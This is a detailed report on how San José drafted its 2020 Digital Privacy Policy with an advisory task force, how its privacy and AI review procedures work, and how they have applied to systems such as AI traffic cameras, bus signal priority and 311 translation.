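# San José's Digital Privacy Policy and the Digital Privacy Advisory Task Force

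## How San José wrote its privacy principles and policy, 2018–2020

The Digital Privacy Policy of San José, California, governs how the city's departments collect, use, share and store information that could identify a member of the public. The City Council approved it on December 8, 2020, as Council Policy 0-46, and it took effect on July 1, 2021. It is based on six Privacy Principles that the Council had approved in September 2019. A volunteer body of outside experts, the Digital Privacy Advisory Task Force, advised city staff during the drafting but had no power to approve or block anything. The policy requires departments to put new technology through a privacy review, and in 2023 the city based its review of AI systems on that procedure.

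### Why the city wanted one policy

In March 2016 the Council unanimously approved a Smart City Vision, which aimed to make San José the most innovative city in America by 2020, according to a city memorandum (Harkness, 2017). Over the next several years the city deployed or tested license plate readers, gunshot detectors, predictive policing and public Wi-Fi running on Facebook's Terragraph system, according to Vice's *The ‘Capital of Silicon Valley’ Is Ignoring Its Privacy Experts*. Systems like these can record people who have not asked the city for anything, such as drivers passing a camera. Some departments had their own privacy rules, but the city had no detailed common policy.

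At Mayor Sam Liccardo's direction, staff recommended a privacy policy in the city's broadband and digital inclusion strategy, which was approved in November 2017, Techwire reported. Dolan Beckel, who directed the city's innovation office, gave public trust as the reason. Rob Lloyd, the chief information officer, later told the task force that a formal governance structure could also let the city adopt new technologies and services without encroaching on privacy.

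In May 2018 the city engaged the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, part of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. The clinic, which charged no fee, advised the city to write a set of principles first, with input from residents and specialists, and then base a policy on them. According to the city's official summary, *San José Privacy Principles*, the Harvard team found no true standard for cities to follow. Few American cities had written both principles and a policy, and the team thought federal inaction made a local policy necessary.

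The city took advice from a staff working group, the task force and the public. The Digital Privacy Working Group, made up of senior staff and founded that same May, met monthly and did the drafting. The City of San José's *Privacidad digital*, a Spanish-language page from after the Council's vote on the principles, lists fifteen members, including staff from the police and fire departments, the city attorney's office, the library, housing and the mayor's office. To reach the public, officials held three forums, in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, and a consulting firm, CivicMakers, helped with outreach. An early project description posted by Cities for Digital Rights, a network of city governments, described all three groups as vetting, amending and approving the principles, but the task force never formally approved them.

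### The charter and the first members

The City of San José's *Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce* (2018), a two-page charter dated November 12, 2018, set out the task force's terms. The task force would "validate and provide input on" the principles and the privacy policy for particular smart city uses. Members needed a deep background in digital privacy policy, familiarity with emerging technologies, security design and data management, and experience working with government. They would serve for one year and meet quarterly for at most two hours. City staff would publish agendas a week before each meeting and minutes a week after.

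The charter provided for ten seats, and the city filled eight.

| Sector | Seats | First members |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit organizations | 3 | Victor Sin, American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California; Roxana Marachi, San José Silicon Valley NAACP, a civil-rights organization |
| Technology industry | 2 | Heather Patterson, Intel Labs; Michelle Finneran Dennedy, Cisco |
| Academia | 2 | Bob Lim, San José State University; Irina Raicu, Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, Santa Clara University |
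| Law enforcement | 2 | James Randol, retired San José police captain |
| Another city or county | 1 | Mike Shapiro, chief privacy officer of Santa Clara County |

One nonprofit seat and one law-enforcement seat stayed empty.

Because some members worked for companies that might sell to the city, they had to follow its procurement and conflict-of-interest rules. They could not make sales pitches, take part in the city's open tenders, or recommend products that would directly benefit their employers.

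The charter required a two-thirds majority for any recommendation, and the staff working group would "not accept or consider dissenting opinions as part of a recommendation". This would give staff a single position from a mixed group, but it also meant that the three nonprofit members could not block a recommendation by themselves. Two-thirds of ten seats rounds up to seven votes, which is the number the other members held. If all seven supported a recommendation, staff would receive it without the nonprofit members' objections.

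### Drafting the principles

Staff had already drafted principles when the task force first met on November 27, 2018. The agenda for that day, the City of San José's *Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce Kickoff* (2018), included a chance for members to vet them. Seven of the eight members attended or sent someone, and Don Heider, the Markkula Center's executive director, represented Santa Clara University. CivicMakers had the group plot each draft principle against cybersecurity, the public's right to privacy and the city's ability to use data. Members wanted more time with the text. According to the City of San José's *San Jose Privacy Advisory Taskforce Meeting #1* (2018), they first asked for language on accountability and on enforcement of the principles. They also agreed to give staff consensus recommendations in January.

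The next meeting came on February 14, 2019, with six members and version 1.2 of the draft. The City of San José's *San Jose Privacy Advisory Taskforce* (2019), that day's agenda, called for "consensus driven" edits. Members instead made suggestions aloud and promised to send detailed ones afterwards, as the City of San José's *San Jose Privacy Advisory Taskforce Meeting Minutes* (2019) show. The suggestions were fairly specific:

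- The city should consider whether it could offer people "real choice" about their data, and whether it could make its algorithms transparent.
- It should align the principles with industry standards such as IEEE P7000, an engineering standard on ethics in system design.
- It should look at differential privacy as a possibly more realistic alternative to anonymity. This technique adds calibrated random noise to the results drawn from a database, so that they reveal very little about any one person in it.
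- Any new staff responsible for privacy should hold full-time posts that the city itself pays for.

On April 10, five members reviewed version 1.4. Staff explained which edits they had adopted at the task force's request, and why, and the members agreed on several more, according to the minutes in the City of San José's *San Jose Privacy Advisory Taskforce* (2019). The minutes are the best evidence that the task force changed the principles, but they don't describe any of the edits. Members also had doubts about the public outreach and asked for a clear method for the coming Spanish and Vietnamese focus groups and for the public feedback form. Lim offered his university's help with the form.

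The city cancelled the next meeting, scheduled for August 14. It would have been the last scheduled chance for a vote under the two-thirds rule before the Council took up the principles on September 17. When the task force met again on October 9, only Marachi, Raicu and Sin came. The City of San José's *San José Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce Meeting Minutes* (2019) record members' observation that the Council had approved the principles with input from individual members "but with no formal group recommendation or vote". Staff also agreed to clarify the task force's role and official responsibilities by the next meeting, almost a year after the first.

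### The six principles

The Council approved the principles by ten votes to none, with one member, Jones, absent. In the San Jose City Council's *Resolution No. 79245* (2019), council members credited the task force with guidance, which is accurate and claims no more than that. The city made these promises to its residents:

1. "We value privacy." Privacy is an inherent human right, and the city will evaluate the risks fully before it collects, uses or shares anyone's information.
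2. "We collect only what we need." The city limits collection to what its services and the law require, and asks the community for its views on what it gathers.
3. "We are open and transparent." The city discloses what it collects, for what reason and to what use, and publishes its policies in a form people can understand.
4. "We give you control over your data." Residents get the information they need to decide about sharing their data, and can see what the city has collected from them. The city also keeps processes to ensure the data are accurate.
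5. "We share only what we need." The city anonymizes information before it leaves the city, "except in very limited circumstances", and holds vendors and business partners to its privacy requirements.
6. "We design for privacy and security." The city builds both into its systems, keeps its protections up to date and follows strict protocols after a breach.

The text meets the members' requests only partially at best. It does not address enforcement, which members raised at their first meeting, or algorithms. The fourth principle offers information for an informed decision, which is less than the "real choice" discussed in February, because a resident can be well informed about a street camera and still have no way to decline it. The fifth relies on anonymizing data, although members had suggested an alternative. Members may have won other changes between versions 1.2 and 1.4 that the minutes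 leave out, but the evidence that they influenced the points named in the minutes is weak.

### From principles to policy

For the second step of the Harvard plan, the city advertised for a senior privacy policy analyst, whose sole job would be to develop the policy. Beckel told Techwire that the post had a two-year budget, though the advertisement described it as an "overstrength" position, one added to normal staffing, through June 30, 2020. The post was temporary, but members seem to have had a permanent arrangement in mind. City officials expected drafting to take three to six months and hoped for a Council vote in late summer or early fall of 2020.

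Staff brought three models to the October 2019 meeting: the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); Seattle's privacy program; and a privacy framework from a US agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The City of San José's *Agenda* (2019) lists the question "What are we missing?" after them. The three members present supported the city's approach and workplan. They wanted machine learning experts and the city's technology contractors to take part in the drafting, and they advised staff to concentrate on the 10 percent of cases that general policy frameworks handle badly. Members and staff also agreed that new technologies should start as small pilots.

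Sarah Papazoglakis, the new privacy analyst, led the fullest working session, on February 13, 2020. Seven members attended, including Harvey Jang, who had succeeded Dennedy in Cisco's seat. Three handouts were attached to the City of San José's *Agenda* (2020). The NIST handout was a checklist for setting privacy values and roles, knowing the legal duties, re-evaluating risk as technology changes, and handling complaints. Seattle's was an organization chart with a chief privacy officer, a three-person team that carries out impact assessments, and an outside working group that writes its own civil-liberties assessment for every report on a surveillance technology. San José's task force had no comparable duty. The third handout, which stood in for the GDPR, was an "Accountability Wheel" from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank, with seven elements: leadership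 and oversight, risk assessment, policies and procedures, transparency, training and awareness, monitoring and verification, and response and enforcement.

Members judged the wheel the most comprehensive of the three and the best practice from an industry perspective. Working in small groups, they prioritized its first three elements and drafted a prototype governance model, according to the City of San José's *San José Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce Meeting Minutes* (2020). Enforcement was again not among the priorities, although members discussed the need to include more than three elements from the start. They were to review the elements of the policy itself in April 2020.

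That meeting does not appear in the City of San José's *Digital Privacy Advisory Task Force*, the official list of meetings, which shows none between February 13, 2020, and August 10, 2021. Vice counted five consecutive quarterly meetings that the city cancelled, during a period when it also tested gunshot detection. City officials told Vice that they had suspended the task force because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Members said that it did meet in October 2020, and Vice's reporters saw emails confirming this. The analyst's post fell vacant in July 2020, and no one held the city's main privacy job again until October 2021.

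The pandemic partly explains why the task force did not meet in public. The innovation office responsible for the privacy policy was also helping to distribute food that summer, according to the City of San José's *Smart Cities and Service Improvements Committee Workplan* (2020). But work on the policy continued. On October 7, 2020, officials added a written update on the policy's "completion" to that Council committee's schedule for November 5, before the policy went to the full Council. The Council met online on December 8, according to the City of San José's *City Calendar* (2020), and the task force could presumably have done the same. If the members discussed a finished draft as a group, they most likely did so at the unrecorded October meeting.

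It is hard to establish how much of the adopted text came from the task force members. The City of San José's *Digital Privacy Policy* (2020) provides for a chief privacy officer, an evaluation of privacy risks and a set of review procedures, which match the three priorities of February 2020. It also has passages on accountability and on explaining automated systems, which members had raised by early 2019. But the three priorities were the first three items on a handout that staff had chosen, and Seattle already had a chief privacy officer, so staff could have reached the same provisions without the task force. Action minutes log topics and outcomes, and a resolution gives the final wording and the vote, but neither shows who proposed a given line or which proposals staff turned down. The charter's rule on dissent also made it less likely that losing arguments would be recorded.

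The policy had been in force for almost six weeks by the next published meeting, on August 10, 2021. The City of San José's *Agenda* (2021) began with "Reintroductions" and then covered how the city would put the policy into practice.

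## What the policy requires and how the city reviews a technology

Council Policy 0-46 is five pages long, including one page of definitions. Its core is a list of seven elements that departments must follow "to the extent permissible by law". The adopted text mixes firm requirements with promises to try, sometimes within a single element.

| Element | Firm duties | Softened duties |
|---|---|---|
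| Notice | Tell people about the collection, use and sharing of their information at the time of collection | Make "every reasonable effort" to give a privacy notice with basic municipal services |
| Retention | Follow the city's retention schedule; delete or de-identify information when its period ends | None, though public-records law prevails in a conflict |
| Minimization | Collect only what services and city business need; mask identifying data | Buy new systems that can mask data "to the extent practicable" |
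| Accountability | Keep documents, open to the public and outside monitors, that demonstrate compliance | Take "reasonable steps" to investigate a breach and notify people |
| Accuracy | Set up ways to correct errors in automated systems; keep some human input and oversight in decisions | Make "every reasonable effort" to explain these systems to the public |
| Sharing | Follow clear procedures and sign agreements with outside recipients | "Strive" to make sharing effective within the policy |
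| Equity | None of its own | "Strive" to advance equity; "work to mitigate" bias in data and algorithms |

The retention rule is the clearest of these. The human-oversight rule is firm but vague, since "some degree" of human input could mean a careful review or just a signature.

The strictest sentence in the policy, under minimization, is that departments "must" anonymize, pseudonymize or otherwise mask identifying data when a service needs it. This is hard to take literally, because a fire inspector cannot contact a building's owner through an anonymous record. The City of San José's *Privacy in Practice*, a web page of past decisions, includes an approval for a system that stores names and addresses for that purpose. In practice, departments seem to have to mask only the identifying data that the service can do without.

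The city's current public summary, *Digital Privacy*, is less strict than the policy in some places, where the city "will strive" to give notice and collect little data. It is stricter about automation, requiring human input from staff before they make any decision. Neither text sets a penalty for departments that break the rules or gives residents a way to enforce them, despite an early request from task force members.

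### What the policy covers

The policy protects the public's personally identifiable information (PII), which means information that can identify someone directly or indirectly. The City of San José divides it into five categories:

- Personal data, such as names, street and email addresses, and the IP address of a computer or phone.
- Sensitive or demographic data, such as biometric and genetic data, racial or ethnic origin, and religious or political affiliation.
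- Image data: pictures that identify someone by face or context.
- Recording data: audio or video that identifies someone by face, voice or context.
- Geolocation data: information tied to a device or vehicle that can identify someone by location or by patterns of movement.

This broad definition covers a driver whose face does not appear in the picture, if the car and the place are enough to identify them.

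The same appendix defines "tracking technology" as anything that collects, stores or transmits personal information, location data, images or recordings that could be used to identify, monitor or surveil people, draw inferences about them or predict their behavior. This is close to what other cities call surveillance technology, but the term "tracking technology" appears nowhere else in the policy. The policy requires no hearing, vote or extra safeguard for it, so a street camera starts out under the same rules as a sign-up form for a swimming class. The definition may be left over from a draft that had a separate section on surveillance, but nothing in the text explains it. Any stricter treatment has to come from the review procedure, which staff wrote and can revise.

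### Who decides, and the exceptions

Under the policy, the City Manager designates a chief privacy officer to lead the work. That officer and the chief information security officer "adjudicate" technologies and projects. If they recommend changes, the City Manager may order the department to make them. The Council's Smart Cities and Service Improvements Committee monitors the city's privacy efforts, but the policy gives it no vote on individual projects. The two officers must also review the policy every year and take any updates to the committee and the Council. The policy does not mention the task force.

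In October 2021, three months after the policy took effect, the city founded its Digital Privacy Office to carry it out. The head of the office, formerly the Digital Privacy Officer, is now called the AI and Privacy Officer. The city's *San José Digital Privacy Manual* describes the office's procedures. This report uses the August 2023 edition.

The policy has four exceptions:

- Emergency response. First responders may collect the personal information they need, and their practices "may fall outside" the policy. They "will attempt" to honor the Privacy Principles whenever possible, and constitutional limits still apply. Emergency call centers may follow different protocols.
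- Personnel data. Separate human resources policies cover what the city holds as an employer.
- Police and fire notices. The notice element does not apply to either department, because each has separate policies.
- Older departmental rules. The policy does not preempt policies that departments already had.

The exceptions for police notices and older rules matter most for surveillance. The police run several of the systems that record passers-by, who are unlikely to learn of the recording without a notice. When the city assessed license plate readers, older rules in the police department's duty manual still governed their use, according to the City of San José's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Monterey Rd and Curtner Ave Traffic Safety Monitoring* (2021).

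The city's review of a technology can restore some protections that the policy's exceptions remove. For example, the protocol for police gunshot detectors, which appears in the City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment*, requires signs telling people that recording technology is in use.

### The seven steps

Every new technology or data project needs a review, and older projects that use personal information may need one too. When a department buys technology, the privacy review is automatically part of its procurement request. When staff want to use personal information in a new way without buying anything, they have to file an inquiry with the city's help desk with "PRIVACY REVIEW" in the subject line. This makes it hard to buy technology without a review, but a free trial or a new use of old data gets reviewed only if someone remembers to ask.

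The City of San José describes seven possible steps:

1. Proposal. The department explains the project's purpose, the data it involves and who will have access.
2. Initial assessment. The office carries out a threshold analysis, which rates the privacy risk as low, medium or high. It approves low-risk projects at this point.
3. Data Usage Protocol. The office checks whether an existing protocol covers this type of use. If one does, the project generally moves straight to step 5. If not, the department and the office draft one.
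4. Public engagement. The office posts the draft online for comment. For high-risk projects that apply citywide, it also meets in person with communities that have trouble commenting online because of language or internet access.
5. Privacy review. A medium-risk project gets a short review. A high-risk project gets a full Privacy Impact Assessment, which covers all seven elements of the policy. The city's Cybersecurity Office often does a separate review.
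6. Submittal. A high-risk project without an approved protocol goes to the City Manager's Office and then, pending that office's review, to a Council committee. The city publishes the protocol and the privacy review.
7. Monitoring. The department reports each year on metrics set in advance, and the public can keep commenting.

A Data Usage Protocol is typically one to three pages long. It lists authorized and prohibited uses and sets rules for collection, storage, retention, sharing, security, training and annual reports. Step 3 saves a lot of work because a protocol covers a type of use rather than a single installation. Once a protocol for traffic cameras exists, the transportation department can add another camera without a new round of comment. People who live near the new camera can still comment on the protocol, but the city might not consult them again before the camera goes up.

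None of the seven steps involves the task force or requires a vote of the full Council, although the Council did vote on the protocol for license plate readers in 2022. The task force may have had an indirect influence, since the manual credits Santa Clara County's privacy office with key help on the approach, and the county's chief privacy officer had sat on the task force.

### How the office rates risk

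The threshold analysis determines how much scrutiny a project gets, based on the type of data, the purpose, the notice people receive, and the consent they give.

| Risk | Type of data | Purpose | Notice and consent | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Anonymous, or not about people | Benefits the community, with no reasonable harm to anyone | Clear notice and recorded consent | Quick approval |
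| Medium | Identifying but not usually hidden: name, address, photograph | Benefits particular people, with no reasonable harm to them or others | Clear notice, perhaps without consent, such as a sign at an intersection | Short review; possibly public comment |
| High | Usually kept hidden: Social Security number, immigration status, health or criminal records | Punitive or significantly harmful to someone, including law enforcement | Little or none | Full Privacy Impact Assessment and public comment; possibly meetings and a report to the Council or a committee |

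The manual has no formula for combining the three ratings, so the office has to use judgment when they differ. A department can also lower its rating by redesigning the project. In the City of San José's example, a camera that counts cars records faces and license plates. If the department keeps only the counts and deletes the footage immediately, the risk falls from medium-high to low.

After the review, the office weighs the privacy risk against the project's "civic value", such as better services or greater equity. The value must clearly outweigh the risk. The manual plots the two on a grid, from "No-Brainers" (low risk, high value) to "No-Go's" (high risk, low value). Neither has a unit of measurement, so the grid is better for explaining a decision than for predicting one. According to the manual, "Rarely will the DPO reject a project outright", and the office can negotiate most high-risk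 projects. So if a review has an effect, the main one is probably on the project's conditions, not on whether it goes ahead.

### An example: the AI traffic cameras

In 2022 the transportation department put a system from Currux Vision through the review. The software analyzes video from intersection cameras. It counts vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and flags events such as near misses, speeding and red-light running. Engineers wanted to use the data to compare intersections before and after safety changes, starting with four pilot sites.

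The published documents do not give the project's risk rating, but the manual's criteria suggest a medium rating. The cameras capture faces and license plates, the purpose is general road safety, and a sign notifies drivers, who cannot opt out. Police can access some of the video, which suggests a higher rating because law enforcement is a high-risk purpose.

The privacy officer approved the system on the condition that the department keep only short clips, record no audio and delete all other images. The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocol for a Vision Based Traffic Data Collection* (2022) adds the details:

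- Engineers may use the measurements for traffic safety, signal timing, planning and new equipment.
- Clips of safety incidents may last at most 10 seconds, and the department stores them for one year. It keeps anonymous traffic counts for at least two years.
- The system does not read license plates or recognize faces.
- City staff may not use it to issue traffic tickets, watch for crime or investigate anyone's immigration status.
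- Police may request clips for a criminal investigation that is already under way, but they may not use the system to start one.
- Signs must stand on every approach to the intersection.
- The department must report each year on how often it uses the system and how accurate the system is.

These are real limits, and the annual reports that the City of San José has published make it possible to see how the project turned out. They give these accuracy rates:

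| Measurement | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle counts | 95% | 95% | Not retested |
| Pedestrian counts | 47%, then 94% after staff moved the camera | 82% | Not retested |
| Red-light running | 66% | 29% | 86% in September, 91% in October |
| Near misses | 11.5% | Left out as "highly inaccurate" | No figure |
| Crossing on yellow | No figure | No figure | 32% |

The samples are tiny, with the 2023 figure for pedestrians based on just 11 people at one intersection. The method for measuring red-light accuracy also changed after 2022. For 2022, staff checked 32 of the system's detections and found 21 correct. For 2023 and 2024, they compared the system's total with their own count, so a false alarm could cancel out a missed violation. The drop from 66 to 29 percent may therefore not be real, though the later improvement to 91 percent probably is.

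The 2023 accuracy figure for vehicles is also slightly wrong. The three published error rates, for cars going straight, turning right and turning left, average 6.9 percent, which gives an accuracy of 93 percent. To get the published 95 percent, one has to divide the sum of the three rates by four instead of three. The next year's report repeated the figure.

The privacy officer found the department in compliance every year. For 2022 and 2023, the officer reviewed the access logs, the system's accuracy and a summary of the program. The finding for 2024 mentions accuracy and the summary but not the logs. By then the department counted 11 systems, although its report names only ten locations. Under the protocol, the department was to move the main data storage from street cabinets to a secure city server once it had more than ten units, but the 2024 report does not mention a move. The department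 had also requested the alert for crossing on yellow, which the protocol does not list as an event, without changing the protocol.

None of this proves a breach, but an outside reviewer might have asked about it, and the procedure does not require anyone outside city staff to check the reports. The reports do include some embarrassing numbers, and the privacy officer responded to them by recommending that staff check flagged events before using them in traffic planning, but did not make this a condition of using the system.

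### What the city has refused

Three of the published rejections have nothing to do with license plate readers:

- Smart light poles. A vendor offered a pilot of 10 poles with cameras and sensors and planned to expand across the city. The review found that the system did not handle its video securely.
- Tracking bands for schoolchildren. A vendor offered the city $10,000 to let it give children light bands that would record their location and health information at school. The officer cited the sensitivity of children's data and the unclear value to students, families and the school.
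- Cameras to follow homeless people. A vendor proposed to identify and track chronically homeless people in public places. The officer found this highly invasive, since the people concerned posed no immediate threat to life and no threat of serious injury or serious property damage.

The decisions seem sensible, and they show that the office can reject a proposal. However, the list cannot be used to calculate a rejection rate, because the City of San José calls it "non-exhaustive" and city staff chose the entries. Four of the 15 entries are rejections, yet the manual describes outright rejection as rare. The list also leaves out proposals that departments withdrew and projects that never went through review.

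All four rejections, including one about sharing license plate data, concern vendor proposals. The list has no case in which the officer turned down a system that the police or another department was determined to have, which would be a much better test of the office's independence.

### San Diego's alternative

San Diego requires its City Council to vote on surveillance technology, while San José's Policy 0-46 lets the Council take up a technology but never obliges it to vote on one. San Diego's surveillance ordinance dates from 2022 and followed a controversy over the undisclosed use of streetlight cameras, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). Under the version in the City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), a department must hold a community meeting in every council district where it would use the technology, then send an impact report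 and a proposed use policy to a Privacy Advisory Board. The board only advises, and if it takes no action within 90 days, the department can go to the council without it. The council may approve a technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil rights will be safe, and that no effective alternative has a lower cost and less impact on those rights. People can sue the city over material violations. The 2024 amendments exempted many databases and the fixed security cameras that protect city property. They also let departments use older technology without review until September 9, 2026, a date confirmed in the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026). The council reviews its approvals every year. In December 2025 it voted 5 to 3 to keep all 54 technologies before it, as Tamrat reported in the *Voice & Viewpoint*, a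 San Diego newspaper. In November 2026 it withdrew its authorization for the police department's Flock license plate cameras and, by 5 votes to 2, for the department's "Smart Streetlights", according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026).

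## How privacy review became the basis of AI review

San José's 2020 privacy policy set rules for automated systems before the city had a way to review them. The city promised to correct errors in these systems, keep some human input into decisions, and try to inform the public and reduce bias. But the privacy review rates projects by their use of personal information, so a system that uses none can get quick approval even if it works badly.

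In 2023 the Digital Privacy Office added an algorithmic review. The city's *San José Digital Privacy and AI Manual* (July 2023) applies it to any "algorithmic system", meaning a system, software or process that uses algorithms to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition covers a lot of ordinary software, so the manual gives examples of what does and doesn't need a review.

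| Review required | Review not required |
|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Search bars |
| Identifying someone by comparison with many records, as in license plate readers and facial recognition | General website recommendations, such as videos on the city's YouTube channel |
| Algorithms that cost more than $250,000 a year | Notifications about related events |
| Algorithms regularly used to justify search warrants, seizures or other limits on rights | Service apps that people choose to use, such as the app for San José 311, the non-emergency helpline |
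| Algorithms used to levy fines or taxes | |
| Automated decisions that traditionally need human review | |
| Algorithms that deny or enable access to city services, such as translation for 311 | |

Most of the systems that need a review affect people's rights or their access to services. The $250,000 rule has a different purpose, which the manual gives as "effectiveness". If an algorithm costs the city enough to fall under this rule, a review checks whether it works, even if it is harmless.

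### What the office added to the review

The algorithmic review uses the same seven steps as the privacy review, with extra work at four of them:

- Proposal. The department explains how it would use the algorithmic system and what the benefits would be.
- Risk analysis. The office carries out a second threshold analysis, which considers whether people can opt out and how much harm the system could do. The potential harm depends on the type of output, the level of human oversight and the area of life affected. Software that completes words in an email is low-risk. Software that makes hiring decisions without human oversight, and that applicants cannot avoid, is high-risk.
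- Assessment. The department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a form about the reasons for automation, testing, appeals, human oversight, and effects on rights, health and economic status. The vendor fills in a Vendor AI FactSheet, modeled on an IBM Research project, which covers training data, performance, bias, and the conditions in which the system works well or poorly.
- Publication. The office adds the approved system to the Algorithm Register, a public list, and posts both forms online.

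Low-risk systems get approval after the risk analysis.

Building the AI review on the privacy review was practical because technology purchases already had to go through the office. But the AI review also kept the privacy review's weaknesses, including the lack of any outside check.

Privacy review and AI review shared a manual only briefly. By August 11, 2023, the City of San José had a manual on privacy alone, and a separate handbook later covered the AI rules.

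### One entry: green lights for buses

The register dates from January 2023, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2024), a directory of civic technology projects. An early entry concerns LYT.transit, software that tracks each bus, predicts when it will reach the next intersections and requests priority at the traffic lights there. The transportation department wanted it for routes 66 and 68 of VTA, the local transit agency.

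In its impact assessment, published by the City of San José, the department said that older systems needed equipment at each signal and that doing the job by hand would take too many staff. Employees had tested the software by riding buses and comparing predicted arrivals with real ones. The department answered "N/A" to the questions about rights, economic status and health. If the predictions were wrong, drivers on side streets could wait longer. If the system failed, staff could turn it off and buses would wait at lights as before.

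LYT's FactSheet, attached to the City of San José's *AI System review*, describes a statistical (regression) model that estimates arrival times in seconds. LYT retrains the model weekly on bus locations, routes and schedule data. It evaluates the model by mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual arrival times, but the FactSheet doesn't give the figure. When asked for a validation report from either the vendor or an independent party, LYT linked to its own report on its first deployment.

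The city approved the system, citing a 2019 pilot in which travel times fell by more than 15 percent, the low risk of human bias in the training data, and a coming update that would show performance in real time. It also told staff to keep comparing bus travel times before and after installation and to consider other routes if the benefits continued.

This review came too late to influence the purchase much. When the department filled in its form, the software was already running at 121 of the 122 intersections on the two routes. The approval also set no measure for delays on side streets, the main drawback the department had identified.

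A privacy review alone would have had little to examine, since the data are about buses. The AI review put on public record how the software works, how it can fail and how the city should judge it. The city has since expanded the system to all 24 bus routes, according to Route Fifty's *California city taps AI to improve public bus service and increase ridership* (2026). The Office of Mayor Matt Mahan's *City of San José Announces 20% Faster Bus Trips Citywide Using AI* (2026) credits it with a 20 percent increase in bus speeds. Over a fixed distance, that would cut travel time by about 17 percent, close to the 2019 result.

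### How much the FactSheets tell the city

The review of the 311 translation system found a more serious problem: the system is weak at translating Vietnamese into English, which staff depend on to understand Vietnamese speakers' requests. Residents can write to the helpline in Spanish or Vietnamese, and a Google model that the city trained further on its own examples translates their messages into English. The City of San José's *AI System review* uses BLEU scores, which measure how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Vietnamese to English scored 34, compared with 67 for Spanish to English and 74 for English to Vietnamese.

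The office judged the translations "still usable" and approved the system, but told the city to improve them. The FactSheet says in a footnote that Google strongly discourages comparing BLEU scores across languages, so the gap may overstate the difference in quality. Even so, a score of 34 is near the bottom of the range the FactSheet labels "understandable to good".

City staff seem to have written at least part of that FactSheet themselves. The field for good operating conditions states that there is no specific documentation and continues, "We can infer", whereas a vendor would presumably know the conditions.

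Vendors' answers can lack evidence. In the *AI FactSheet* for its live speech translation service, Wordly acknowledges a bias toward masculine pronouns in some translations. But when asked for a study of bias or accuracy, the company cited none and replied that models of this type generally don't have bias that affects accuracy or reliability. A FactSheet shows what a vendor is willing to put in writing, but the city needs its own tests to check the claims.

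### The city grades itself

San José identified testing as a weakness when it compared its program with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST released in 2023. City staff graded the program from 1 to 4 on each of the framework's 72 items. A 1 meant no action, a 2 meant early-stage work, a 3 meant a fully established practice, and a 4 meant a fully established practice that was constantly improving.

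| Category | What it covers | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | A culture of risk management | 2.3 |
| Manage | Setting priorities among risks and acting on them | 2.3 |
| Map | Understanding the context and identifying its risks | 2.8 |
| Measure | Assessing, analyzing and tracking risks | 1.7 |

All four averages are below "fully established". The city partly attributed the low grade for measurement to the many items about developing AI models, since it buys most of its systems. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A buyer also needs stress tests, records of errors, checks on whether a system's performance drifts over time, and procedures for retiring a system, all of which the city listed as gaps. The traffic camera reports, in which one accuracy figure was based on 11 pedestrians, are consistent with the low grade.

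The city also found that it needed a formal AI policy, staff training and better ways for users to report problems. It planned to draft the policy and explore working with a third party on evaluation.

The grades are a rough guide at best. The people running a program have reasons to grade it generously, although they may also want low grades to support a budget request, and the city expected to identify budget needs from this exercise. The recommendations were already part of the city's 2023–2024 strategic plan. The published summary leaves out the 72 individual grades, so outsiders cannot dispute them. Staff also complained that many items were redundant, and they gave those items nearly the same rating, so some practices counted more than once in the averages.

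### The handbook and the AI Policy

The City of San José's *AI Handbook* (March 2024) renamed the algorithmic review the AI Review and the register the AI Inventory. It also dropped the $250,000 rule. An AI system now needs a review if the purchase is large enough to require a request for proposals, the city's formal invitation for bids. A vendor's update to a product can also trigger a review. When rating harm, the office now considers how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. If the rating is unclear, as a rule of thumb it chooses the higher one.

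Search warrants, fines and taxes no longer appear among the examples of what requires a review. Their removal may only simplify the list, since the list is not exhaustive and the handbook elsewhere includes ticketing and fines among high-risk uses.

The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024), number 1.7.12 in the city's administrative manual, took effect on June 28, 2024, and made the AI Review an official duty. It has eight principles: effectiveness, transparency, equity, accountability, human-centered design, privacy, security and safety, and workforce empowerment. The privacy principle requires AI systems to protect personal information in accordance with the Council's 2020 Digital Privacy Policy, so the AI Policy adds to the earlier rules without replacing them.

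It also prohibits some uses outright, including:

- "Real-time and covert" biometric identification, which means recognizing people by physical traits such as their faces.
- Analyzing people's faces or movements to classify their emotions.
- Fully automated decisions that substantially affect someone's rights or safety, with no meaningful human oversight.
- Social scoring, which means tracking and classifying people by their behavior, socioeconomic status or personal characteristics.
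- Manipulating the behavior of people or of specific vulnerable groups.

The first ban is ambiguous. It may not cover a camera that identifies people in real time if a sign tells them about it.

Staff who learn that an AI system has caused harm must tell their supervisor, the privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations within 24 hours. The policy does not require them to tell the person harmed. If a system no longer produces a positive outcome, the city must stop using it unless the chief information officer makes an exception or approves a gradual phase-out.

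Employees who break the AI Policy can lose their jobs, and vendors can face claims for damages. The privacy policy has no such penalties. However, the AI Policy has a weaker political basis, because two officials, Chief Information Officer Khaled Tawfik and City Manager Jennifer Maguire, signed it, while the Council approved the privacy policy in a public vote. Their successors could presumably change the AI Policy in the same way.

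An AI project can fall under both the privacy policy and the AI policy. One pilot uses cameras on city vehicles to find potholes, trash and blocked lanes. The City of San José's Data Usage Protocol for the pilot bans using the data to identify anyone and requires staff to delete or de-identify the data within a month. It also sets accuracy and bias as criteria for comparing vendors. The city's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* cites both policies as the rules for the system.

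### What the task force was asked about AI

The task force heard about the AI review early. Its agenda for January 25, 2023, lists updates on the review's approach and process (City of San José, 2023). The register opened that same month, so staff had probably settled much of the design by then.

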